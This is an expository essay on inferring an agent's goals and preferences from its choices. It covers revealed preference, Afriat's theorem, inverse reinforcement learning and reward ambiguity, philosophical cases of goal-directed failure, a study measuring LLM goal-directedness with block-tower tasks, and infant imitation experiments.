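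The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such cycles. Suppose she bought $x_1$ when she could have afforded $x_2$, bought $x_2$ when she could have afforded $x_3$, and so on up to $x_n$. GARP requires that she did not buy $x_n$ when $x_1$ was strictly cheaper. Unlike the weak axiom, it allows her to be indifferent between bundles that cost the same.

Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) examined what an observer can infer from the weak axiom alone. A shopper who satisfies it acts as if she had a separate "local" utility function for each pair of options. If she isn't maximising a single utility function, the observer may learn too little about what she wants from the usual methods of recovering preferences.

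### Building a utility function

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. *Afriat's theorem* applies to shoppers who always prefer more and face fixed prices within each period. For these shoppers, some utility function makes every purchase the best they could afford if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the construction. The observer looks for a utility $u_k$ for each purchase $x_k$, and a positive number $\lambda_k$ for how much an extra dollar would have been worth at the time. For every pair of purchases, these must satisfy

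$$u_s - u_k \le \lambda_k \, p_k \cdot (x_s - x_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the list of prices in period $k$. In words, the gain from switching to another purchase must be no greater than the value of the extra money it would have taken.

Nora would have saved $2 by switching in either week. Her first purchase must therefore be better than her second by at least $2\lambda_1$, and her second must be better than her first by at least $2\lambda_2$, which is impossible. Omar would have needed an extra $1 to switch in either week. If we set both $\lambda$s to 1, the utilities of his two purchases can differ by up to 1 in either direction. For $c$ coffees and $b$ buns, the theorem then gives

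$$U(c,b) = \min\{u_1 + c + 2b - 10,\;\; u_2 + 2c + b - 10\}$$

If $u_1 = u_2 = 0$, Omar is indifferent between his two purchases. If $u_1 = 0$ and $u_2 = 0.5$, he prefers the second, and if those values are swapped, he prefers the first. All three functions are consistent with everything he bought.

The numbers are also only *ordinal*: they rank bundles without measuring how much better one is than another. Any transformation that keeps the ranking, such as cubing every utility, fits equally well. We therefore can't use the numbers to say that Omar likes coffee twice as much as buns, or that he likes it more than Nora does. The shape of the function may be misleading too. Krishnamurthy points out that if a finite record fits any utility function that assigns higher utility to larger bundles, it also fits one that is continuous and concave. An observer could therefore never discover from such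 a record that Omar prefers extremes to mixtures.

Even so, we can sometimes make a precise prediction from the record. Suppose that in the third week coffees and buns both cost $1 and Omar has $7, enough for either of his earlier purchases. He won't buy 5 coffees and 2 buns, because that would have cost only $9 in the first week, when he spent $10 on 4 coffees and 3 buns. The same argument rules out every purchase with fewer than 3 buns or fewer than 3 coffees. If he buys whole items and spends all his money, he will repeat one of his two earlier purchases, though we can't tell which.

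This test also avoids Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. A function that gave 1 to Nora's two purchases and 0 to everything else would fit what she did, but Afriat's theorem excludes it by requiring that more is always better. The observer doesn't need to know what Nora ought to want. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) compares the theorem to one by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that tests whether someone's probabilities are coherent.

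The same mathematics applies to agents other than shoppers. Krishnamurthy applies it to a radar that adjusts its settings as it tracks a drone. The drone's manoeuvres replace prices, and the radar's responses replace purchases. The drone's operators can then test whether the radar is maximising some utility function and, if so, estimate which functions it could be maximising.

### What did the chooser think she was choosing?

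The economist Amartya Sen objected that the same act can mean different things on different menus. A polite guest who would like an apple leaves the last one in the basket, but takes one if there are two. Her choices look inconsistent, because she chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, but she has a good reason for both. A menu can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well.

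Economists can reply by describing the options in more detail. Taking the last apple is then a different option from taking one of two, so the guest's choices no longer conflict. Beck discusses a similar case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Someone drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. Her choices are consistent if we distinguish tea before a meeting from tea on a relaxed day.

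This reply is reasonable, but it needs a limit. Otherwise Nora could say that buns in the first week and buns in the second are different goods, and nothing she bought would violate the axiom. The observer first has to decide which differences the chooser cares about, as with Richard Ngo's traveller who paid to go in a circle.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck illustrates this with another of Thoma's examples, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. If we infer that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, we will probably mispredict what she does next time. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that game theory makes the problem especially clear. Suppose Nora and Omar want to meet but can't contact each other. Nora would rather meet at café B, but she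 goes to A because she expects Omar to go there. She can choose only where she goes, and the outcome also depends on where he goes. We can't infer from her choice where she would rather meet unless we know what she expects him to do.

One reply is to assume that people know what they are choosing. Models of consumer choice usually do this, and the assumption is sensible for coffees and buns. Another reply is that by "preferences" economists mean only patterns in choices. Dietrich and List reject this behaviourist view. Thoma defends it, partly because it lets economists set aside disputes about psychology and apply the same theory to agents who decide in very different ways.

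Beck answers that economists can have those advantages while treating preferences as mental states, provided they define each state by what it does rather than by how the brain produces it. Beck also describes a drawback of the behaviourist view. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then a diner's preference can't explain why she chose it.

These objections are stronger against some versions of revealed preference than others. Beck separates the mathematical methods from two claims: that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that preferences are just patterns in choices. Sam's wasabi is a serious problem for both claims. It doesn't undermine the methods, because Afriat's theorem is true whatever preferences are. But an observer who uses the theorem to infer a goal has to establish separately what the chooser believed.

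### From purchases to policies

A shopper gets what she pays for straight away, but many actions matter mainly because of the rewards they lead to later. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of computing which reward functions would explain a policy in such cases. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They meant it for studying how people and animals learn, and for giving a machine a reward function that nobody knew how to write by hand.

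Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much as possible. Ng and Russell started with a policy, assumed that it was optimal, and asked which reward functions could have produced it. In their basic case the reward depends only on the state. If $R$ lists the reward in each state, $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, then following the policy gives each state the value

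$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Let $P_a$ contain the corresponding probabilities when the agent takes action $a$ instead. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,V \ge 0$$

In words, the policy's own action must lead on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action does.

Setting every reward to zero always satisfies this condition, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Giving every state the same reward has the same effect. In Afriat's theorem, the assumption that more is better rules out this indifference, but an observer watching someone move around a town has no equivalent assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore can't test whether the agent is maximising anything, since some reward function will always fit.

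Ng and Russell responded by choosing the reward function that made the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Their method has to limit the size of the rewards, because doubling them all would double the margin. It avoids the zero reward, and a computer can carry it out efficiently. But choosing the widest margin is only a convention.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

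The zero reward is easy to reject, but others that fit are more plausible. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found another change that has no effect. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, which they call its *potential*, and whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add

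$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. This is *potential shaping*. It works because almost everything cancels when we add up the discounted rewards:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

For example, suppose a walker can be at home or in a café. At each step she can stay where she is or walk to the other place. The discount factor is ½, so a reward one step later counts half as much. Now give home a potential of 0 and the café a potential of 4:

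| What she does | First reward | Added term | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks to the café | −1 | ½ × 4 − 0 = 2 | 1 |
| Stays in the café | 2 | ½ × 4 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| Walks home | −1 | ½ × 0 − 4 = −4 | −5 |

With the first reward, staying in the café for ever is worth 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, so walking there from home is worth −1 + ½ × 4 = 1. Waiting one step before going is worth ½. With the second reward, staying in the café is worth 0, walking there is worth 1, and waiting one step first is again worth ½. In both cases she walks to the café and stays.

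We would describe her goals differently under the two rewards, though. With the first, she likes being in the café and puts up with the walk. With the second, she enjoys the walk, gets nothing from being in the café, and stays only because she would hate to leave. Other potentials for the café give other mixtures of these motives.

Rewards for actions she never takes are even less certain. Suppose we change only the first reward for walking home, from −1 to 3. Leaving the café would now give her more immediately than the 2 she gets from staying, but she would still stay, because leaving would be worth 3 + ½ × 1 = 3½ in total and staying is worth 4. We learn from her staying that leaving is worse overall, but not how much worse.

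Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full range of rewards that fit an optimal policy in a known environment. Choose any value $\Psi(s)$ for each state. A reward function fits if, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. Optimal actions have to deliver exactly the chosen value, and all the others can have any reward that leaves them below it. This set includes the results of rescaling and shaping but is much larger. It doesn't contradict Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed that rescaling and shaping are the only changes guaranteed to be safe when we know nothing more about the environment.

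Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer needs an agent's true reward function to understand its motives, but not to imitate it. For example, an observer who wants to copy the walker on an ordinary day can use either reward in the table.

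Now suppose the café locks its door, so that walking there just brings her back home. Under the first reward, where she gets -1 for walking, she will stay at home, but under the second, where she gets 1, she will keep setting off for the locked café. It's a mistake to treat the 1 as the fixed value of walking, because it includes the value of getting into the café. If we recalculated the term the potential adds for a walk that ends at home, it would be 0 and the two rewards would agree again.

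Uncertain outcomes add a further ambiguity. Suppose the walker gets a window seat half the time. She may get a reward of 2 from a window seat and nothing from any other, or 1 from either. Her average reward is 1 in both cases, so she behaves the same way. But if another café offered only window seats, the first kind of walker would value it twice as much as the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a reward can depend on an action's outcome and the chances of the outcomes change, the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour can disagree completely about the action's new value.

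### How economists and computer scientists narrow it down

Economists have their own version of inverse reinforcement learning, called *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they use nearly the same mathematics, although they developed separately.

Economists start from the fact that people in what looks like the same situation make different choices. They can still assume that everyone takes the best option, if some of what affects the choice is visible to the chooser and not to the economist. The walker may know that she slept badly, for instance. If these hidden influences follow a particular probability distribution, the Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula from the first section, even though she never makes a mistake. Writing $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking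 action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards, we get

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')]$$

If she walks to the café on 73% of mornings and $\beta = 1$, walking is worth 1 more to her than staying at home. An economist could learn less from a walker who always went. But the formula gives only differences between values. With two places and two actions, there are four rewards to choose and only two probabilities to explain, so many combinations of rewards fit.

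One reward function that fits the behaviour is trivial. Rawat and Rust note that if $\beta = 1$, we can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. Walking would get log 0.73, or about −0.31, and staying at home log 0.27, or about −1.31. These rewards fit perfectly, but an agent with them would have no reason to care where its actions led. This is much like Shah's trivial utility function.

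This reward can still be useful because it differs from the true one only by potential shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that it preserves the difference in value between any two policies. As long as the environment stays the same, an economist can use it to tell which of two policies would serve the walker better without knowing her true reward.

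To go further, economists usually assume that they know the discount factor and that people have *rational expectations*, meaning that their beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities. This assumes away Hausman's objection. Sometimes researchers can do the reverse and infer beliefs from a known goal. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, assumed that professional tennis players want to win. They could then use the direction of players' serves to infer how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed.

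Economists must also restrict the reward itself. They may assume that it has a simple formula with few unknowns, or that they know the reward for one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. If we know that staying at home is worth 0 to the walker and leaving the café is worth −1, only the first reward in the table fits. If we wrongly assume that leaving the café is worth −5, we get the second reward. It would explain her past behaviour equally well, but we would wrongly expect her to keep walking to a locked café.

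Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied people reading serialised fiction, who can stop at any time. They assumed that readers get nothing more from a story once they stop reading it. This assumption let them separate how much readers enjoyed a chapter from how much they were looking forward to the next.

Computer scientists more often choose a rule for picking one reward function from the many that fit. Ng and Russell's widest margin is one such rule. Another, from Ziebart and colleagues, selects the most random policy that matches the demonstrations on average. MacDermott and colleagues used the same principle to measure goal-directedness. An observer who only wants to imitate the expert may not need to pick a reward function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of a route, such as distance, hills and scenery. Abbeel and Ng showed that a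 policy with the same average total of each feature as the expert's earns the same average reward whatever the weights are, so a machine can do as well as the expert without learning the weights.

A machine that has to cope with new conditions needs a reward that doesn't depend on the old ones. Fu, Luo and Levine proved that their method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state and each action has a predictable outcome. They tested it on a simulated four-legged "ant" by disabling two of its legs. A policy learned by imitation failed completely, while an agent trained on the recovered reward learned a new way to crawl. But Rawat and Rust warn that rewards seldom depend only on the state in economics, where actions usually have costs of their own, as walking does for the walker who dislikes it.

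The two fields choose different restrictions largely because they use the results differently. Researchers at Google inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips in Google Maps, and improved the quality of the app's recommended routes by 16–24%. They wanted good routes on existing roads, so it didn't matter much if several reward functions recommended the same ones. Gillingham and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars. The tax had changed little, so they had to estimate what car owners wanted and use that to calculate how they would respond.

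Predictions of this second kind depend heavily on the restrictions, but researchers can sometimes test the predictions. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to families in the control group of a field experiment on school subsidies in Mexico, and it accurately predicted how the subsidies changed the behaviour of families who received them. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showed that the observer doesn't need the true reward to predict the effects of certain changes in the environment, because every reward function that fits the old behaviour predicts the same new behaviour. For other changes the predictions differ, and the observer has to defend the restrictions or watch the agent in more than one environment, as a later section discusses.

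## Can an agent act for a goal and be bad at reaching it?

The methods in the previous section assume that the agent always takes its best option, but most agents sometimes fail. An observer who inferred goals directly from results would make mistakes, such as concluding that a person who missed a train wanted to miss it.

An agent can act for a goal and still fail to reach it, as the Go program AlphaGo shows. Someone who takes the intentional stance and treats AlphaGo as playing to win can predict that it will beat almost anyone. But Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, points out that it would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a later program that is strictly better at Go. It would be strange to conclude from those losses that AlphaGo no longer plays to win, since only its opponent has changed and both players in a game can try to win even though at most one will.

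Whether an agent is pursuing a goal depends on how it chooses its actions, but achieving the goal also depends on its competence and on things it doesn't control. If AlphaGo is playing to win, we should expect moves that improve its chances, whoever the opponent is, though we shouldn't assume that it will win.

### Four ways to fail

Suppose a walker sets out for café B and never gets there. There are several possible reasons:

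| Cause | What happens | What an observer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | She takes the quickest route, but a burst pipe has just closed the street | Sensible choices with a bad result, and success on most other days |
| False belief | She walks straight to B's old address | An efficient route to the wrong place, and a change of direction once she learns the new address |
| Poor search | She has a correct map but reads it badly and tries one dead end after another | Many attempts, with more mistakes on complicated routes |
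| Little effort | She looks down one street, doesn't see B and goes home | Few attempts, though she does better when more is at stake |

A single walk often fits more than one row. Even with a long record, we may not be able to tell false belief from poor search, because people who search badly end up with false beliefs. A weak chess player makes a losing move because he thinks it is good, and he thinks so because he didn't look far enough ahead.

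Varying a task's difficulty can help show whether an agent that fails lacks the skill or the goal. Arghal and colleagues found that their grid-navigating language model's performance varied with the task's difficulty but held up well under changes to the grid that left the difficulty the same. This suggests that when the model failed, it lacked skill rather than the goal. The researchers also tested the model's basic abilities first, to help distinguish the two.

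Skill and effort can be hard to tell apart too. In a comment on Shimi's post, one of the researchers behind Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method for inferring goals from failed plans suggested modelling skill and effort separately. In that method, an agent with limited computation searches for a plan, using a rule of thumb for which partial plans look promising. An agent that has a good rule but stops searching early may do no better than one that searches for a long time with a bad rule.

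Of the four kinds of failure, only a lack of effort is also evidence about how much the walker wants to get to B. If getting there is worth only slightly more to her than avoiding a short walk, giving up after one street may be her best choice. She could fail in any of the other three ways and still want very much to get there.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before AlphaGo. In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's course. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by the heat of its target. Later theorists with similar views looked for behaviour that is *plastic*, reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different paths, and *persistent*, compensating for disturbances. In *The property of goal-directedness*,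 Tugby (2024) gives the example of a falcon, which heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that a cat may crouch in front of a mousehole when there is no mouse. No signals from a mouse can guide the cat, and it will never catch one there, but it still seems to be after a mouse. This is the problem of the missing goal-object. Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism of goal-directedness measures includes a recent version, in which a mouse searches a maze that has no cheese. Rosenblueth and colleagues did allow for machines that overshoot their target every time and never recover, but in those cases the target exists.

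If we stop requiring success, we need another way to tell what the cat is after, since it could just as well be crouching to wait for a bird. An obvious suggestion is that its goal was to catch a mouse if it would have chased and caught one that appeared.

In one of Tugby's counterexamples, the cat's owner produces some salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat forgets the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. The test can also lead us to attribute goals the cat doesn't have. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that doesn't mean it was waiting for cream. It is hard to exclude obstacles such as the salmon, because there are too many to list. If we define an obstacle as anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the test becomes the trivial claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

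Tugby suggests that we might do better to treat goal-directedness as a real property of some systems, as some philosophers treat fragility. On this view, the property explains what a system would do in other circumstances but doesn't consist in what the system would do. This may be a better account of what goal-directedness is, but an observer still has to detect it from behaviour. The cat's response to a mouse is good evidence of goal-directedness, even though salmon would sometimes distract the cat.

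The philosopher Douglas Ehring's imagined bird of prey is a harder case for the observer. It aims to kill, but it systematically misses and only wounds. An observer who looks only at results would become more confident with each attack that the bird wants to wound. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, propose signs of a goal that don't depend on success, including how an action ends. An agent may recognise that it has succeeded and move on, persist, or give up in a way that makes sense given the goal. A bird that wants only to wound should lose interest once the prey is hurt, so if it attacks again, it was probably trying to kill.

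Donald Davidson gave an example in which the agent can't tell whether he is succeeding. A man presses heavily on a page as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, but isn't confident that the writing is reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson argued that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is doing so intentionally. Davidson was objecting to Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people know what they are intentionally doing.

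The example also shows that what the man is trying to do is distinct from what he can report about his progress. If only seven copies are legible, he has not made ten, but he was still trying to. An observer who never sees the copies can still learn something about his goal from how hard he presses, since a single copy would need much less pressure.

### Shimi's measure of focus

Shimi wanted a measure that would recognise a weak Go player as trying to win. *Focus* is based on the idea that a learner training to reach a goal is aiming at it even while it is still bad at reaching it. The calculation has four steps:

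1. Write the goal as a set of target states, $G$, and define a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning can produce from this reward, including those of learners that have had little training. Call this set $\text{Pol}_G$.
3. Choose a way to measure the distance between two policies. If neither involves randomness, we can count the situations in which they choose different actions.
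4. Find the distance from the observed policy $\pi$ to the set. The smaller it is, the greater the focus:

$$\text{focus}_G(\pi) \propto \frac{1}{\min_{\pi' \in \text{Pol}_G} d(\pi, \pi')}$$

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose a direction at each of ten junctions. It differs from the best policy for reaching the depot at four of them, so it looks fairly unfocused if we compare it only with that policy. But it differs from a half-trained learner's policy at just one junction. If we measure the distance to the closer policy, the distance is 1, and the robot gets credit for making the kind of mistakes a learner makes.

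It is hard to say which policies belong in the set. Training can start from any policy, so if we include untrained learners, every policy is in the set and has maximal focus on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the learner's estimate for every state at least once. A commenter replied that a program that had visited every position in Go would be extremely good at it, so this requirement would exclude the weak players that the measure was meant to include. If the program generalises from the positions it visits to others, the requirement could be too easy to meet. Shimi came to doubt the requirement but had no replacement.

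Rohin Shah raised a related problem in his *Alignment Newsletter*. Someone who wants to eat sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit, which turns out to be bitter. A learner that had already updated on every state would know the fruit was bitter and avoid it, so trying it lowers the person's measured focus even though the experiment was sensible. Shimi answered that the person's focus could still be high if such mistakes were rare. Shah also warned against allowing every possible learning algorithm, because some would output a fixed policy whenever they were given a particular goal. Shimi accepted that reinforcement learning might not be the right basis for the measure.

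Trivial goals are also a problem, because if every state counts as a target, every policy is optimal and has maximal focus. Shimi proposed giving less weight to goals that include more states, so that moderate focus on a narrow goal could count for more than maximal focus on a trivial one.

Two different goals can also produce almost the same policy. One commenter described a long row of states in which an agent can either move on to the next state or go back to the start. Suppose one agent gets its reward in state 5 and another in state 6. Their policies differ only in state 5, where the first turns back and the second goes on. If there are 1,000 states, each agent has almost maximal focus on the other's goal. Anyone who watches the agents reach state 5 can tell them apart, although Shimi thought that behaviour might not distinguish the two goals. The measure hardly reflects this difference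 because it gives state 5 no more weight than any of the hundreds of states that neither agent ever visits.

Goals of the form "A or B" also cause problems. A system that only ever fetches bananas seems to have maximal focus on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". The commenter who raised this case suggested testing the system in many environments and using its lowest score. One environment would have no bananas, only a chessboard on which the system could win in one move. A system that wanted either outcome would play the move, while one that wanted only bananas would ignore it.

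Shimi liked this idea but doubted it would work, arguing that focus on a broader goal is always at least as great as focus on a narrower goal it contains. This doesn't seem to hold here. Where there are no bananas, every policy is equally good at fetching them, so the system's focus on bananas remains maximal, but its focus on "bananas or chess" falls because it ignores the winning move. The repair therefore helps, but the observer must know what the system would do in environments where it may never have been.

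### How bad can an agent be?

In 2021 Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman divided competence into two parts. *Ideal accomplishment* is how far an agent can get toward its goal, such as the range of opponents a Go player can beat. *Efficiency* is how quickly or directly it gets there, such as how few moves it takes to win. They concluded from earlier work that a more goal-directed agent should be more efficient, but needs only a minimum of ideal accomplishment. Below that minimum, its behaviour wouldn't reveal its goal.

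Jessica Taylor's *quantilisers* are a possible exception to the claim about efficiency. They choose at random from, say, the best 10% of actions rather than always taking the best one. They deliberately give up some efficiency to avoid the side effects of extreme optimisation, but they may still achieve the goal.

The claim about a minimum is clearly right in extreme cases. A stone that wanted cheese would behave like any other stone. A commenter on Shimi's post added that if a system can't learn the rules of a game, knowing that it wants to win helps us predict little except that it will keep playing.

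However, the minimum can't be a minimum rate of success. Scheffler's cat has no chance of catching a mouse at an empty hole, but its crouching there is still evidence that it is hunting. Similarly, in the A-not-B error, infants who have found a toy several times in one place watch someone hide it in another, then reach for the first place again. This reach always fails, but it is some evidence that they want the toy. It isn't conclusive, because they may just be repeating a movement that worked before.

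An observer can infer an agent's goal only if the agent would have acted differently, even very slightly, had it wanted something else. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the mouse that turned towards the cheese 90% of the time scored 0.53 bits per turn. A mouse that turned towards it 55% of the time would score only about 0.007 bits per turn, so the observer would need to see more than 700 of its turns to get as much evidence as from ten turns by the better mouse.

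There is therefore no sharp threshold, and an observer can make up for an agent's incompetence by watching for longer. But this works only if the agent's mistakes are random. If they are systematic, like those of Ehring's bird, a longer record of the same results would only mislead the observer further.

Efficiency has a different drawback, because it does not separate effort from skill. The mouse that succeeds 55% of the time may have a blocked nose and be trying as hard as it can. To find out, an observer would have to compare its performance with what that particular mouse can do.

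### Effort compared with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this comparison for language models. Tom Everitt had also worked on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which the later paper criticises for treating good performance as if it were goal-directedness. The new paper defines goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculates it as

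$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's actual result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the best result possible for an agent with the same capabilities. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the agent could do.

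One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure any block as often as it likes, but the measurements have a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single measurement of a 9 cm block is typically wrong by almost a centimetre, and averaging nine measurements would reduce the error to about 0.3 cm.

To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that used this ability in full:

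1. Take the true heights of the blocks from a run of the tower task.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made in the separate task.
3. Choose the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record the true height of the tower they make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of 17 cm. Suppose the simulation shows that a model could average 16.8 cm with its measuring ability, but its actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that could average only 16.2 cm because it measured less accurately would score 1 for the same towers.

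The other three tasks involve dividing all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible:

- *Cognitive Effort*: The model knows the heights and only has to state its answer. The researchers separately test how many arrangements it can think of, how accurately it evaluates them and whether it can pick the best from a list.
- *Plan and Execute*: The model also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and there is a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears. A further test measures how well the model can build towers to order.
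- *Combined*: The model has to do all this without knowing the heights, so it has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. The researchers ran each task and subtask 30 times per model with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these two were fully goal-directed.

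The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It didn't take them, and it built a worse tower than it could have.

The scores also distinguished a model's ability from its use of that ability. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very highly because they built towers as well in the full task as they did when told what to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect when told what to build but did no better than the other models in the full task, so they scored lower.

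A single failure can still be misleading. In one Plan and Execute run, a model saw a Wikipedia passage about language models, praised the explanation and announced that its task was complete. The lower tower was 5.1 cm high but could have been 8.9 cm. The model had already put a block on the wrong tower before the passage appeared, so the passage may not fully explain the failure, even though it seems to have made the model lose interest.

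Models might also do worse in the full tasks because the conversations are longer. To check this, the researchers took the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse, so length wasn't the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but it still fell well short of what it could do. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

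The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of persistence, where a tower fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. The researchers take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, though all the tests used blocks. When the task was just to estimate a height, however, some weaker models got stuck in a loop and kept measuring, which looks like determination if we only count the measurements.

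This approach gives no score for Rajcic and Søgaard's cheese-craving stone or their mouse at a black hole, though they suggest it could in theory deal with both. Neither the stone nor the mouse can do better or worse than chance, so the fraction's numerator and denominator are both zero.

A more serious concern is that the method assumes models try hard in the subtasks. If a model also makes little effort there, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tasks demand less goal-directedness, and they cite the drop in performance on longer tasks as evidence. The drop suggests that models try harder on the short tasks, but they may still not be trying as hard as they can.

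A low score is also hard to interpret, because it concerns only the goal in the prompt and the model may have others. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which gives a model a reason not to measure a block nine times. If a model measured each block once, we can't tell from the score alone whether its goal of building the tower was weak or it was also trying to finish quickly.

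## How can a goal be inferred from mistakes and failed attempts?

People often recognise a goal that they never see anyone reach, and experiments suggest that they can do this from an early age.

### Children who finish what an adult couldn't

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, asked whether 18-month-olds copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. Forty children each sat across a table from an adult with five unfamiliar objects, including a toy dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard and a string of beads that fitted into a cylinder.

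One group of ten children saw the adult complete each action three times. Another group saw him try and fail three times. For instance, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or he dropped the beads just outside the cylinder. He gave no sign of failure in his face or words. A third group saw him handle the objects without attempting the actions, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

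The children who had seen only failures completed 80% of the actions, and those who had seen the adult succeed completed 76%. The other two groups completed 20% and 24%. Meltzoff then showed 60 more children a failed attempt to pull the dumbbell apart, made either by a person or by a machine with pincers that slipped off the ends in the same way. Of the children who watched the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine.

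A simpler explanation for some of this is that the children may have learned what the objects can do, without working out what the adult wanted. If beads fall against the rim of a cylinder, a child may notice the opening and put them in. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested this with 40 children aged about 19 months. They repeated three of Meltzoff's conditions and added one in which a screen hid the adult, so that the children saw (or, for a buzzer, heard) only the result of each action.

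| What the children saw | Completed the action within 20 seconds | Completed it as their first action |
|---|---|---|
| Successful actions | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% |
| Only the object before and the result after | 48% | 26% |
| The adult handling the objects | 25% | 12% |

The children who saw failed attempts did no better than those who saw only the results, and on first actions they did significantly worse than those who saw the adult succeed. If they already knew what he was trying to do, it is odd that they so often did something else first. However, groups of ten are too small to settle whether they knew, and the difference between 48% and 25% wasn't statistically significant.

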